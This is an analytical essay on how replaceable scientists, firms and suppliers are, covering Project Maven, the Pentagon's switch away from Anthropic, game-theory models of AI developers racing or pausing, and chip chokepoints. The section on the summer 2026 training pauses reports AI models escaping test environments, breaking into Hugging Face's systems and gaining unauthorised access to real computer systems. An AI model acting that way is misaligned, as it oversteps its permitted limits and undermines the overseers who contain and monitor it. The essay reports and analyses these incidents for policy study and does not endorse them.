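A list of repeated discoveries also cannot show how common repeated discovery is, because it leaves out everything that only one person found. In *Little Science, Big Science*, the historian Derek de Solla Price (1963) estimated how many discoveries are missing by imagining 1,000 blindfolded men each reaching for one of 1,000 apples at random. On average, two men would reach for the same apple in 184 cases and three men in 61, which is close to Merton's 179 and 51. But 368 apples would have exactly one taker, which is 58% of the apples that anyone reached for. If discovery works like this, most discoveries had no second person about to make them.

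Merton would have replied that many of those single discoveries only look single. Researchers usually abandon their own attempt when a rival publishes first, so the record shows one discoverer where there would soon have been two. Nobody knows how many attempts were abandoned, so the lists support a fairly high chance of replacement but not a precise estimate.

Merton also thought that great scientists matter even if every discovery they make is replaceable. The physicist Lord Kelvin made at least 32 discoveries that others also made, but it took some 30 other scientists to make them. Replacing him could require many people, some of whom might have been busy with other work.

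### What happens after a leading scientist dies

Unexpected deaths allow a better test, since they remove a scientist for reasons unrelated to the state of the field. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active. They compared the scientists' co-authors with similar co-authors of eminent scientists who lived. After a death, the co-authors published 5% to 8% less, adjusted for journal quality, and their output did not recover. The loss was greater for those who worked on closely related ideas, which suggests that losing the scientist's ideas reduced their output more than losing help with grants or contacts.

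*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared the narrow fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died early with fields whose leaders survived. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published about a fifth fewer papers in the field, while people who had never worked with the scientist published about 8% more. The newcomers' papers drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Newcomers were slower to enter fields where the dead scientist's collaborators still controlled journals and research funding.

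In these studies, others did replace the leader, but they took the field in a new direction. The leader had been keeping others out while producing work. In a dangerous line of research, the substitute could therefore pose a much greater or much smaller risk than the original, and it is hard to know beforehand which. The evidence also comes from academic biology, where an outsider can start with a modest grant, whereas an outsider to nuclear weapons or advanced AI needs far more money and equipment.

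### One physicist and several spies

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb, because he feared that Germany would build one first. He left Los Alamos in December 1944, after learning that the Germans had given up, and historians usually name him as the only scientist to leave for reasons of conscience. Thousands of people worked at Los Alamos, and his absence had no visible effect on the schedule. The first test took place seven months after he left.

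Rotblat's example might have mattered more than his labour if his colleagues had known why he left. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalls agreeing to keep his reasons from them and to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland, so his departure couldn't persuade anyone else to go. An estimate of his impact should also include what he did after leaving. He helped to found the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss arms control, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with them.

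Unlike Rotblat, who withdrew his labour, spies at Los Alamos added knowledge to another country's project. Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet test, in August 1949, used a close copy. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years. In 1951 the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated the saving at 18 months or more. Holloway's range is plausible, because Soviet physicists had a lighter and more powerful design of their own, which they tested successfully in September 1951.

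The saving was limited partly because the Soviet Union also had to find and process enough uranium for a bomb. Theodore Hall, a young physicist at Los Alamos, independently passed on information about the same design, so removing Fuchs alone would probably have delayed the Soviet project by less than the full one to two years.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. That gap underestimates how long the Soviet Union would have needed without an American project, because American secrets helped the Soviet one. Similarly, the gap between a leading AI developer and those that follow it underestimates how long the followers would have needed without the leader, because they also benefit from its work.

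### Google leaves Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon began Project Maven, which used AI to find objects in drone footage, and hired Google and other companies to work on it. Google's employees protested when they learned of this in 2018, and the company decided not to renew its contract. People often say that Palantir, a data-analysis company, then took its place. The Next Web's *Palantir took over Project Maven* (2019) is an early example, and *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also describes Palantir as stepping in.

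According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of a book on Project Maven, the US military kept using Google's object-recognition algorithms in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. Another company then maintained the algorithms until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and ended the work. Since 2018, Palantir had been developing a different product, a platform that displays data from many sources together with the objects that the algorithms find. It became the Maven Smart System, which the US military now uses for intelligence and targeting.

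Other companies shared the recognition work. Tech Inquiry, which studies government contracts, reports that between September 2018 and February 2020 Project Maven awarded three contracts to ECS Federal and one to MORSE, and made an agreement with Carnegie Mellon University. Silicon UK's *Microsoft, Amazon Win Project Maven Contracts* reports that Microsoft had subcontracts worth $30 million under ECS Federal from 2019, and Amazon had subcontracts worth $20 million from 2020. Those subcontracts don't mention Maven by name, so their link to it is inferred from related contracts that do. Poulson (2023), who found the subcontracts, doubts in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* that Palantir "took over" from Google.

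The project therefore had no obvious interruption, but the successors may not have matched what Google would have built. One of them, Rebellion Defense, reportedly failed. A member of the Maven team has claimed that resistance at Google delayed the technology, and that without the delay ten Afghan civilians would not have died in a mistaken American drone strike in Kabul in 2021. He had a stake in the project and did not estimate how long the delay was. If he is right, Google was only partly replaceable, and its departure did harm instead of preventing it. But if AI makes strikes easier to order and so more frequent, as some critics fear, any delay may have saved lives.

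The withdrawal had less effect on the market in the long run. By 2023 the Pentagon had named Palantir the only suitable supplier of its platform, giving the company a position Google never had. Less than seven years after promising not to build AI for weapons, Google dropped that promise. In 2026 it agreed to let the military use its models in classified systems for "any lawful purpose" (Fortune, 2026).

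### The Pentagon drops Anthropic

The US government forced Anthropic out as a supplier. In 2024 Anthropic had become the first company to put advanced AI models on the government's classified networks, and its Claude models supplied the language abilities of the Maven Smart System. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk.

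A successor was available the same day, when OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, according to Reason's *Anthropic Labeled a Supply Chain Risk, Banned from Federal Government Contracts* (2026). It helped that the Pentagon already knew the alternatives. Documents obtained by Biddle (2026) in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* confirm that in July 2025 it had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreements with seven companies for its classified networks.

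Deploying the new models took longer. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not simply switch on another model in a classified system. The Pentagon sped up the switch by changing its own procedures. New suppliers said that approval for secret networks now took under three months instead of 18 months or more, according to *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*, a Reuters story carried by Republic World. A customer without the power to rewrite its own rules might have waited much longer.

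Accounts differ on how quickly the Pentagon stopped using Claude. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that Michael said in September that about 90% of the classified work had moved, and that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, but several people familiar with the work said that Claude had still been in use the week before, including in operations against Iran. The BBC's story, republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, also describes Claude as deeply built into Maven. The Pentagon had missed its own six-month deadline by more than five weeks, which fits the sources' account better than Michael's. The change took 220 days from the order to the Pentagon's 5 October statement.

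Accounts also differ on whether the new models are as good as Claude. Pentagon staff told Reuters in the spring that they considered Claude superior and were reluctant to give it up. Michael says Maven's users now prefer newer versions of ChatGPT and find xAI's Grok much faster, though he led the campaign to replace Claude. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home equalled four hours on government systems. Much of that difference came from the systems, which did not let the official build AI agents or connect the models to email, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models.

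The terms changed more clearly than the technology did. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) allows the models to be used for all lawful purposes but bars them from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. An amendment of 2 March also bans intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI supplies the models only through the cloud, runs its own safety software, and says its contract has more safeguards than Anthropic's had. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argued in the days after the deal that the protections against surveillance were weaker than OpenAI claimed.

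In the published wording, the limit on weapons rests largely on what the government already requires of itself, while Anthropic had refused some uses even if they were lawful. The Pentagon did not want a substitute that would refuse in the same way. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Google and xAI had earlier accepted "all lawful use" and removed some restrictions from their models. A Pentagon draft for OpenAI asked for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon both say that the final contract does not contain this phrase, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*, but OpenAI has not published the whole contract. In the formula, the chance of replacement was close to 100%, but the substitutes' risk remains uncertain because it depends on technical safeguards that outsiders cannot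 inspect.

Anthropic lost a customer but went on developing AI. According to the company's own figures, reported in Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*, about 500 American government organisations were using Claude by late October, and weekly use of its government version had grown about eightfold since February. The 220 days therefore measure how long one determined customer needed to change suppliers, and are a poor guide to how much later the next generation of models would arrive if Anthropic stopped training models.

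## What do rivals do when one AI developer slows down?

If Anthropic or another leading developer stopped or slowed its training, the effect on the total risk would depend partly on whether its competitors sped up, slowed down too, or carried on as before. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a fear among American companies and policymakers that slowing down alone would give China the lead. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides would be better off if both held back than if both pressed ahead, but each does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does.

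AI developers may be in this position because each keeps the customers and investment it wins by being first but bears only part of the harm from a catastrophe, which would also fall on its rivals and everyone else. An early model of this problem, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, showed how the value of finishing first can lead developers to neglect safety. In their model, each developer makes a single, final decision. Two newer models look more closely at what happens when one developer holds back.

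### A race between three companies

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, covers a *takeoff period* that begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three identical companies chooses a fixed share of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. It uses another 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

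The *hazard* is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe, such as a loss of control over AI, would occur. It rises with the capability of the AI and the speed of progress, and it falls as safety knowledge builds up. Slowing down gives researchers time to learn more about safety before AI reaches a given level, but it also means the world spends longer at each dangerous level. With Gan's numbers, the first effect is larger, so delay reduces the risk.

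A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. If none occurs, each company has a business worth *B*, and one also wins a prize, Π, for commercial leadership. Arriving early improves a company's chance of winning the prize. A company that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55% chance, compared with a one-in-three chance if all three are level.

In the main example, the prize is worth 3*B*, so each company expects *B* plus a third of the prize, or 2*B* in total. If one company arrives a month later, its chance of winning falls by about 1.7 percentage points, which reduces its expected payoff by 0.05*B*, or 2.5%. Waiting a month longer for everything reduces it by another 0.25%. The delay is therefore worthwhile for the company only if it raises the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by at least 2.75% in relative terms.

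Each company produces a third of the total hazard. If one company's delay cuts the hazard by 2.75%, the same delay by all three would cut it by three times as much, or about 8.3%. Gan calls this figure the *hurdle*. The companies settle at the speed where

*V* = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

*V* is how much the total hazard over the whole period would fall if every company arrived a month later. *N* is the number of companies, and *r* is the cost of waiting a month, 0.25%. Each month's lead multiplies a company's odds of winning the prize against a rival by *e*^*κ*, where *κ* is 0.075. *π* is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain, Π/(Π + *NB*), which is one half here. The first term is 0.75% and the second is 7.5%, so most of the hurdle comes from competition for the prize.

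Under a common rule, all three companies arrive later together, and no company's chance of winning the prize changes. They then lose only 0.25% from a month's delay, and the hurdle is *V* = *r*. Racing companies therefore pass up joint delays worth up to 33 times the resulting loss.

### What one company's restraint achieves

When all three companies race, they use half their computing power for capability research, takeoff lasts 18 months and the chance of a catastrophe is 75%. These figures are inputs to the model. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose *κ* so that the companies would use half their computing power this way. The model then calculates how the figures change when the companies behave differently.

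| Situation | Share spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One restrains itself, two race | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | About 20 months for the faster two | 57% |
| Only two companies exist, and race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
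| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule in the last row would maximize the companies' own combined payoff. It cuts their research spending about 800-fold but makes takeoff less than four times as long. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling the amount used for research only doubles the speed of progress, so a company that spends very little at first still completes takeoff a few years later.

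If only one company adopts the 0.06% share, its rivals slow down a little, from a 50% share to 35%. The company that holds back has almost no chance of winning the prize, so each rival's chance rises from a third to nearly a half. The rivals then have more to lose from a catastrophe, and a month's lead is worth slightly less relative to what they already expect to win.

One company's restraint lowers the risk from 75% to 57%. That is only 27% of the reduction that the common rule would achieve, but it is still a very large reduction in the chance of a catastrophe. Milder restraint also helps. If one company cuts its research share to 10%, the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three do so.

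Most of the 18-point reduction comes from the restrained company itself. If its rivals had stayed at 50%, the model's formulas would still give a risk of about 61%, because a company that slows this much adds very little hazard. The rivals' response accounts for only about 4 points and delays their arrival by only two months.

The benefit of one company's restraint therefore depends heavily on whether each company creates a separate danger. If only the most advanced AI were dangerous, whoever owned it, and the rivals still chose 35%, the risk would fall only from 75% to about 71%. This is the earlier disagreement about whether every developer can cause a disaster or only the winner of the race.

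Removing a company gives a similar result to restraining it. With two racing companies instead of three, the risk is 53%. The comparison with 57% depends on Gan's assumption that the total hazard at a given speed is the same however many companies there are. When one of three companies is removed, the other two in effect take over its share of the hazard, so each carries half instead of a third. The risk still falls because each company has fewer rivals to beat and, with a larger share of the hazard, more reason to be careful.

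If the remaining companies' hazard did not grow in this way, they would behave almost exactly as they do when the third company slows to 0.06%, and the risk would be about 56%. So in this model, very strict restraint reduces the risk nearly as much as leaving does.

### When rivals speed up

Rivals may also respond to restraint by speeding up. When one of three companies slows slightly, the other two become more likely to win. They then have more to lose from a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But a month's lead raises a company's chance of winning most when that chance is near a half, so as the rivals' chances rise from a third towards a half, they also gain more from speeding up.

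Gan shows that when one of *N* companies slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times *B*, and speed up if it is worth less. With three companies the threshold is 3*B*, which is exactly the size of the prize in the main example, so a very small slowdown by one company has no effect on the others. With four companies the threshold is 8*B*. The threshold is lower for larger slowdowns. If one of three companies drops out almost entirely, the formulas imply that the other two slow down as long as the prize is worth more than *B*. Rivals are therefore most likely to speed up when several companies are competing, one of them slows down a little, and leadership is worth only modestly more than what every company would keep anyway.

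### How much depends on the inputs

A 75% risk is at the high end of expert opinion, so Gan repeats the calculation with 25%. The racing companies' hurdle falls from 8.3% to 1.7%, which is still about seven times the hurdle under a common rule. The rule would cut the risk from 25% to 3.8%. Competition for the prize explains less of the race than before. Removing the effect of speed on who wins would by itself close 69% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, compared with 91% in the main case. Both percentages would be much lower if each company took full account of the hazard from its own research, because the two causes of racing strengthen each other.

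Below a risk of about 12%, the companies don't choose the 50% share at any value of *κ*. Even without a prize, they would spend more than that because they lose by waiting and because each ignores most of the hazard it creates. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of the danger from AI have ranged from 5% to 10%, although those are not estimates for a full-speed takeoff.

The results are also sensitive to *κ*, which is based on the assumed speed of the race rather than data about real companies. Halving *κ* lowers the racing risk from 75% to 49%, and doubling it raises the risk to 81%. The ranking of racing, one company's restraint and a common rule is more believable than any of the percentages. The model also omits real companies' ability to change their speed as they learn what their rivals are doing.

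### Requiring safety work or publication

A rule that requires more safety work reduces the risk much less if it does not also limit speed. If all three companies had to spend 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5%, they would raise the share they spend on capability research from 50% to 75%, the most the rule would allow. The risk would fall to about 54%, compared with 4% if they did the same safety work under a common rule on speed. By this reasoning, the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls but not speed, could reduce the risk but would not slow the race.

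More productive safety research has a similar drawback. If it became 25% more productive and the companies kept the same speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But the companies would feel able to go faster, so the risk would fall only to 66%.

Gan finds that companies would have no reason to race if they immediately published every capability finding. They would all advance together, so none could gain a lead. Each company's research would also increase the hazard of the AI they all shared, so each would take that whole hazard into account. They would slow to the same pace as under the common rule, without anyone ordering them to.

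Real publication is unlikely to work this well. A company that publishes late has a lead until then, and one that keeps some findings private has a reason to race on those. Published findings also reach foreign developers, which the model leaves out. The open-weight models discussed earlier are far from this ideal, because they usually come out months after closed ones and their makers can keep later work private.

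### Can restraint persuade a rival to slow down?

In Gan's model, companies choose their speed only once, so they cannot reward a rival for slowing down or punish it for speeding up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that can change speed at any moment and can see what the other has done. Safety improves at a steady rate that is slower than the companies' top speed. There is no risk of disaster while the more advanced company stays within what safety allows. Once it goes further, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both companies' profits. *Racing* means always advancing at top speed, and *pacing* means advancing only as fast as safety does.

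An *equilibrium* is a pattern of behaviour in which neither company could do better by changing its own conduct alone. Whether racing or pacing is an equilibrium depends on how the hazard compares with two cutoffs:

(1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*

Here *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the companies' top speed. A company's profits grow at rate *α* as its own capability increases and shrink at rate *β* as its rival's capability increases. The hazard keeps rising during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh convert it into the constant hazard that would cost the companies the same amount.

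When the hazard is below the first cutoff, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Both companies would rather race together than pace together, because they value the extra profit more than avoiding the danger. An agreement to slow down would go against their interests, even if everyone else would benefit.

When the hazard is above the second cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. At that level of hazard, a company would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

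Between the two cutoffs, both are equilibria. In one example, *g* is 1/2, *α* is 2 and *β* is 1, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. A company with a small lead slows down to the pace of safety. If its rival catches up and then does the same, both companies are permanently safe and earn more than in a race. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety, and it earns about 1.5% less than if it had never slowed down. The leader's decision therefore depends on what it expects the rival to do after catching up.

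The rival races at first in both cases, because in the pacing equilibrium it slows down only once it has caught up. If a rival keeps racing after the leader slows down, this therefore does not show that restraint has failed. The rival's behaviour after it catches up is more informative.

Greater danger, faster safety progress and more patient companies all make pacing easier to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits, so pacing would be easier still if companies also cared about the harm to other people. But their analysis covers just two companies, and a third that refused to slow down could undermine an arrangement between the other two.

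### Why secrecy undermines restraint

Companies usually develop and use new models internally before outsiders know what the models can do. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed delay, *L*, between developing a capability and releasing it. A company that breaks an understanding to advance only as fast as safety does can race unnoticed for a time *L* and build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, where *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the companies' top speed. If *g* is one half and the delay is six months, the lead is worth three months of full-speed work.

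In the middle range of hazard, both companies keep pacing because each threatens to race from then on if it sees the other race. This threat weakens as detection takes longer, because the company that cheats already has a lasting lead by the time its rival finds out. Beyond a certain delay, pacing is no longer an equilibrium. If the hazard is low enough, pacing is impossible whatever the delay, and if it is high enough, pacing survives any delay. Secrecy therefore matters most in the middle range, where the companies could either pace or race.

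One remedy is to let outsiders see a company's unreleased work. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, because their reports could shorten the delay. A company might welcome the scrutiny because it makes the company's own promise to slow down more believable.

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, quoted earlier, argues that a slowdown could make everyone less safe if it simply let the least cautious developers catch up. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. But training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that continued in secret could take the lead.

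The insistence on verification is reasonable given Fudenberg and Koh's results. Gan's model also supports Anthropic's claim that a pause by one company accomplishes much less than a coordinated one, but an 18-point fall in risk from one company's restraint would be far more than a change of front-runner. Anthropic's description fits better if only the leading company poses a danger, because the same restraint then lowers the risk by about 4 points. Neither model can be used to assess the concern about careless developers, because the companies in both are equally careful.

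### The training pauses of summer 2026

A rough test came within weeks. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. On 7 August, OpenAI said it was slowing the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's "critical" level of hacking ability (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

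On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a larger slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and much of the work on Astra were still on hold, but smaller training runs continued. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate but that the company "will act unilaterally in the meantime" (quoted in the online discussion *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*).

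OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, did not publicly follow. Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed its own safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) reports that in the week of the announcement, Anthropic gave business customers limited access to its most powerful model, Mythos 5, through a service that scans code for weaknesses.

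Competitors also kept releasing models. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the pause. On a widely used index of AI capabilities, it scored the same as OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. It also trailed Meta's newly released Muse Spark 1.3, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that OpenAI was now releasing models less often than its rivals.

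On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic, a rival that had seemed to carry on as before, had slowed down too. After the July incidents, it had paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, along with some tests of hacking ability. Most of this work had resumed by the time of the disclosure. Given those dates, the pause was probably already under way when Anthropic said its models would not require one.

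Secrecy therefore concealed restraint in this case, rather than the racing that Fudenberg and Koh worry about. OpenAI could not have responded to Anthropic's pause if it did not know about it. Anthropic knew from 7 August that OpenAI was delaying Astra, but OpenAI described its two-week training pause only afterwards. TechSpot pointed out that OpenAI never said when the slowdown had started or would end.

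### Why the pauses are weak evidence

The pauses were too short and too limited to show much about how rivals respond to real restraint. Companies plan their models months ahead, so Meta had presumably decided to release Muse Spark 1.3 before it heard of OpenAI's pause. A competitor also has little reason to change its plans when another company stops one type of training for two weeks but continues its other research. In Gan's model, by comparison, the restrained company cuts its research to almost nothing for years.

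The companies had also all experienced similar problems. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) reports that Meta had an incident that summer. When several companies slow down after similar accidents, it is hard to tell whether they are responding to each other or to their own accidents. Anthropic attributed its pause to its own incidents.

Other pressures affected all the companies at the same time. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed the Pacing the Frontier letter, which asked the US government to help build a way to slow development. OpenAI and Anthropic were also both preparing to go public. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes them as competing to appear attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers left. Either pressure could have led to the pauses without one company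 influencing another.

It is equally hard to measure how much slowing down sets a developer back. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security measures, and its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. Nick Moës, director of The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, warned that a company that kept slowing down alone risked being "replaced by Anthropic", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. But Astra's position on one index does not show that the pause caused OpenAI to fall behind, since nobody knows how Astra would have scored without the pause.

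Anthropic's experience suggests that a company can show limited restraint without losing its position. In April it froze all changes to its reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks its models train on, for about a month. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Its best model was still ahead of OpenAI's in September. The freeze may have reduced its lead, but it probably also prevented some wasted training, because Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using.

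A better test would require a developer to announce a long pause in advance, while its rivals had no accidents of their own to deal with. Outsiders would also need to know how much computing power the rivals used for research before and after the announcement, and companies currently keep those figures private.

The clearest influence of one company on another that summer came from disclosure. Anthropic began the investigation that uncovered its three incidents because OpenAI had disclosed its own. OpenAI's account of how its AI models escaped also persuaded Anthropic to strengthen the barriers around its test environments. Both models discussed here leave out the possibility that one company's disclosing an accident helps a rival discover the same problem.

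## When is one actor hard to replace?

If one of the leading AI developers stopped, a close rival could soon take over much of its work. Some of their suppliers are far harder to replace. The factories that make the most advanced chips all use machines from one Dutch company, ASML, and no other company could supply those machines for years. ASML is a *chokepoint*, a supplier or step that others need and cannot soon replace.

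### What makes a chokepoint

ASML's most advanced machines print circuit patterns on silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose very short wavelength allows fine detail. Each one weighs about 180 tonnes, according to Verdict's *ASML asserts compliance with China export controls on EUV machines*. The nearest substitute is an older kind of machine that uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. A factory can get finer patterns out of a DUV machine by printing each layer in several passes, but this is slower and costs more.

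A newcomer would also need knowledge that ASML's engineers have gained through practice and that no manual fully records. According to Verdict, Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese researchers led by former ASML engineers had developed a prototype EUV machine. Those engineers evidently took some of the knowledge with them, but a prototype is far from a machine that can run all day in a factory. Epoch AI does not expect China to make its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

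The only maker of a product can still matter little if few others need that product. ASML matters because chip designers, cloud companies and AI developers all depend on the factories that use its machines.

How hard an actor is to replace also changes over time. When a supplier cuts customers off, they can use their stocks at first. They are worst off after the stocks run out and before substitutes arrive. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, so a ban on new sales would do little at first. A ban on servicing the 300 or more ASML machines already in China would work sooner, because without maintenance the share of the factories' chips that are usable would start to fall within 12 to 18 months.

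A chokepoint also restrains others only if those who control it are willing to close it. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make allies such as the Netherlands tighten their rules on DUV machines or face American enforcement. The Dutch government rejected it in November 2026. ASML earned a third of its 2025 revenue in China and also depends on Chinese materials. When China announced export controls on rare earths in October 2025, ASML's finance chief said the company had what it needed for "the next couple of months", according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML is prepared for China's rare-earth export controls*.

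### The key player in a network

Economists can calculate how much a network's activity depends on one member if they know who influences whom. *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted: The Key Player* (Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou, 2006) defines the *key player* as the member whose removal lowers the network's total activity most. In the paper's model, each member chooses how active to be, and benefits more from being active when its neighbours are active too. For example, a laboratory might get more done when it can build on its collaborators' results.

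In the simplest version, a member with no neighbours has an activity of 1. Anyone else's activity is 1 plus *a* times the combined activity of their neighbours, where *a* is the strength of a link. Since everyone's activity depends on everyone else's, the model solves for all of them at once:

*b* = (*I* − *aG*)⁻¹ · **1**

The matrix *G* has a 1 for every pair of linked members and a 0 for every other pair. The identity matrix *I* has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and **1** is a column of ones. The result *b* lists each member's activity, which sociologists call its *Bonacich centrality*. The formula works only if *a* is small enough that mutual encouragement dies away instead of growing without limit.

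If member *i* leaves, total activity falls by

*b*ᵢ² / *m*ᵢᵢ

where *m*ᵢᵢ is the member's own entry on the diagonal of (*I* − *aG*)⁻¹. The fall includes the member's own activity and the activity it encouraged in others. Dividing by *m*ᵢᵢ avoids double-counting influence that travels through the network and returns to the member.

Suppose a hub has links to three outer members, who have no links to each other, and *a* is 0.2.

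| Who leaves | Hub's activity | Each outer member's activity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.82 | 1.36 | 5.91 |
| The hub | – | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| One outer member | 1.52 | 1.30 | 4.13 |

The hub accounts for 31% of the activity, but removing it cuts the total by 49%. Of the 2.91 lost, 1.82 is the hub's own activity and 1.09 is the drop in the outer members' activity once they have no neighbours.

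The key player here is also the most active member, but this isn't always the case. In an example from Ballester and colleagues, one member bridges two tightly linked groups of five, with links to two people in each group. If *a* is 0.2, those four people are the most active, at 9.17 each, while the bridge has an activity of 8.33. Yet removing the bridge lowers total activity from 91.7 to 50.0, while removing one of the four lowers it to 51.3. If *a* is only 0.1, indirect effects matter less, and removing any one of the four lowers the total more than removing the bridge.

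When *a* is 0.2, the best pair to remove doesn't include the bridge. Removing the bridge and then the best remaining target leaves 35.0, whereas removing one of the four from each group leaves 24.4. An authority that can act against two actors should therefore choose them together instead of starting with the most important one.

The model assumes that after a removal, the remaining members form no new links and nobody joins. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Who is the Key Player?*, dropped the first assumption. They used data on the friendships of 173 pupils at an American school and how often the pupils engaged in delinquent behaviour such as smoking, drinking and skipping school. They estimated how friendships form, then simulated removing each pupil in turn and let the others make new friends. Removing the key player cut total delinquency by 7.41%, compared with 1.48% for the most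 delinquent pupil and 1.30% for a pupil picked at random. The ranking of pupils was much the same with fixed friendships (correlation 0.92), so the simpler model was a good guide to whom to remove.

Even in this version of the model, no new pupil replaces the key player. In a market, a profitable gap attracts newcomers, so the model's estimate of the lasting effect of a removal will be too high wherever entry is easy. The next section covers closures of illicit suppliers, which test this prediction.

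The model can also understate the effect of removing a true chokepoint, because its members keep an activity of 1 even with no neighbours. In reality, a chip factory with no lithography machines makes no chips. If the three outer members could not work at all without the hub, removing it would reduce the total to zero instead of 3.00.

### What the chip controls limited

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. With its allies, it also restricts the machines and memory that China would need to make such chips itself. ASML says it has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

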